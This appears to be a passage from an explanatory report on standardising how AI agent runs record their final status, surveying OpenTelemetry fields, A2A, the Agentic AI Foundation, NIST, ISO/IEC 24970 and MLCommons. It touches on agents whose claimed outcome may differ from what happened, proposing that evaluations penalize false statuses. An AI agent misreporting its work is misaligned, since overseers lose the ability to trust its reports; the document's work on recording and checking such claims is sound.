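OpenTelemetry already covers part of the record, with fields for errors, tool calls, evaluation results and the reason a model stopped generating text. That last field describes a model's response, so it may not show that the harness stopped the run. OpenTelemetry has no field specifically for the agent's claim or for side effects. Its shared list of error values contains only a fallback, `_OTHER`, so developers have to choose any other values themselves.

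The AI fields are also still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. OpenTelemetry handles changes cautiously by keeping existing tools on the old version by default and letting users opt in to the new one. A status list would need something similar.

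A small addition would probably have a better chance of being accepted there than a new standard. In March 2026, *OTEP* (thegoo, 2026) proposed a separate layer for agent telemetry, arguing that agent frameworks were producing incompatible records. A maintainer replied that many of the proposed fields already existed and most of the others were under discussion. Another maintainer closed the proposal two weeks later and invited thegoo to report any remaining gaps.

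The Agentic AI Foundation may be the best place to agree on what the status values mean. Since A2A joined on 17 August 2026, the foundation has hosted both A2A and the Model Context Protocol, which use "completed" differently. The foundation's *Working Groups* lists separate groups for reliability (including failure management and recovery), tracing what agents do, and handoffs between agents. SAP, a member, says the groups' task is to define taxonomies and guidelines, based on existing standards where possible. None of the published descriptions mentions a shared list of final statuses. The foundation also has competition from a consortium that Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft have formed to make agents work together, according to iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable*.

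NIST seems more likely to influence what evidence companies keep. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, promises to support standards led by industry and protocols led by open-source communities. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) named evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.)

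An international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, could also help. The draft includes an information model for events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that it had reached the final-draft stage and that a related European standard was out for comment. Both standards support the logging requirements in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. A logging standard can require companies to record how a run ended without defining "impossible".

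A competition also gave developers of theorem provers a reason to use the shared list. MLCommons (2025) announced that it would work with partners including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to develop an open standard for evaluating agent reliability. If its tests required a status for every run and penalized false statuses, the companies would have a reason to agree on the status values.

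Developers can build a status record without waiting for any of these bodies. TruLens' *Semantic Conventions*, from a project that evaluates AI applications, for example, uses OpenTelemetry's fields where they exist and puts its own under a separate prefix so they can't be mistaken for part of the standard. Google Cloud documents that an A2A agent can declare the extensions it supports, and Lossless Group says each task has a metadata field for arbitrary additions. A company could put the whole record in that field now and move it to standard fields later.
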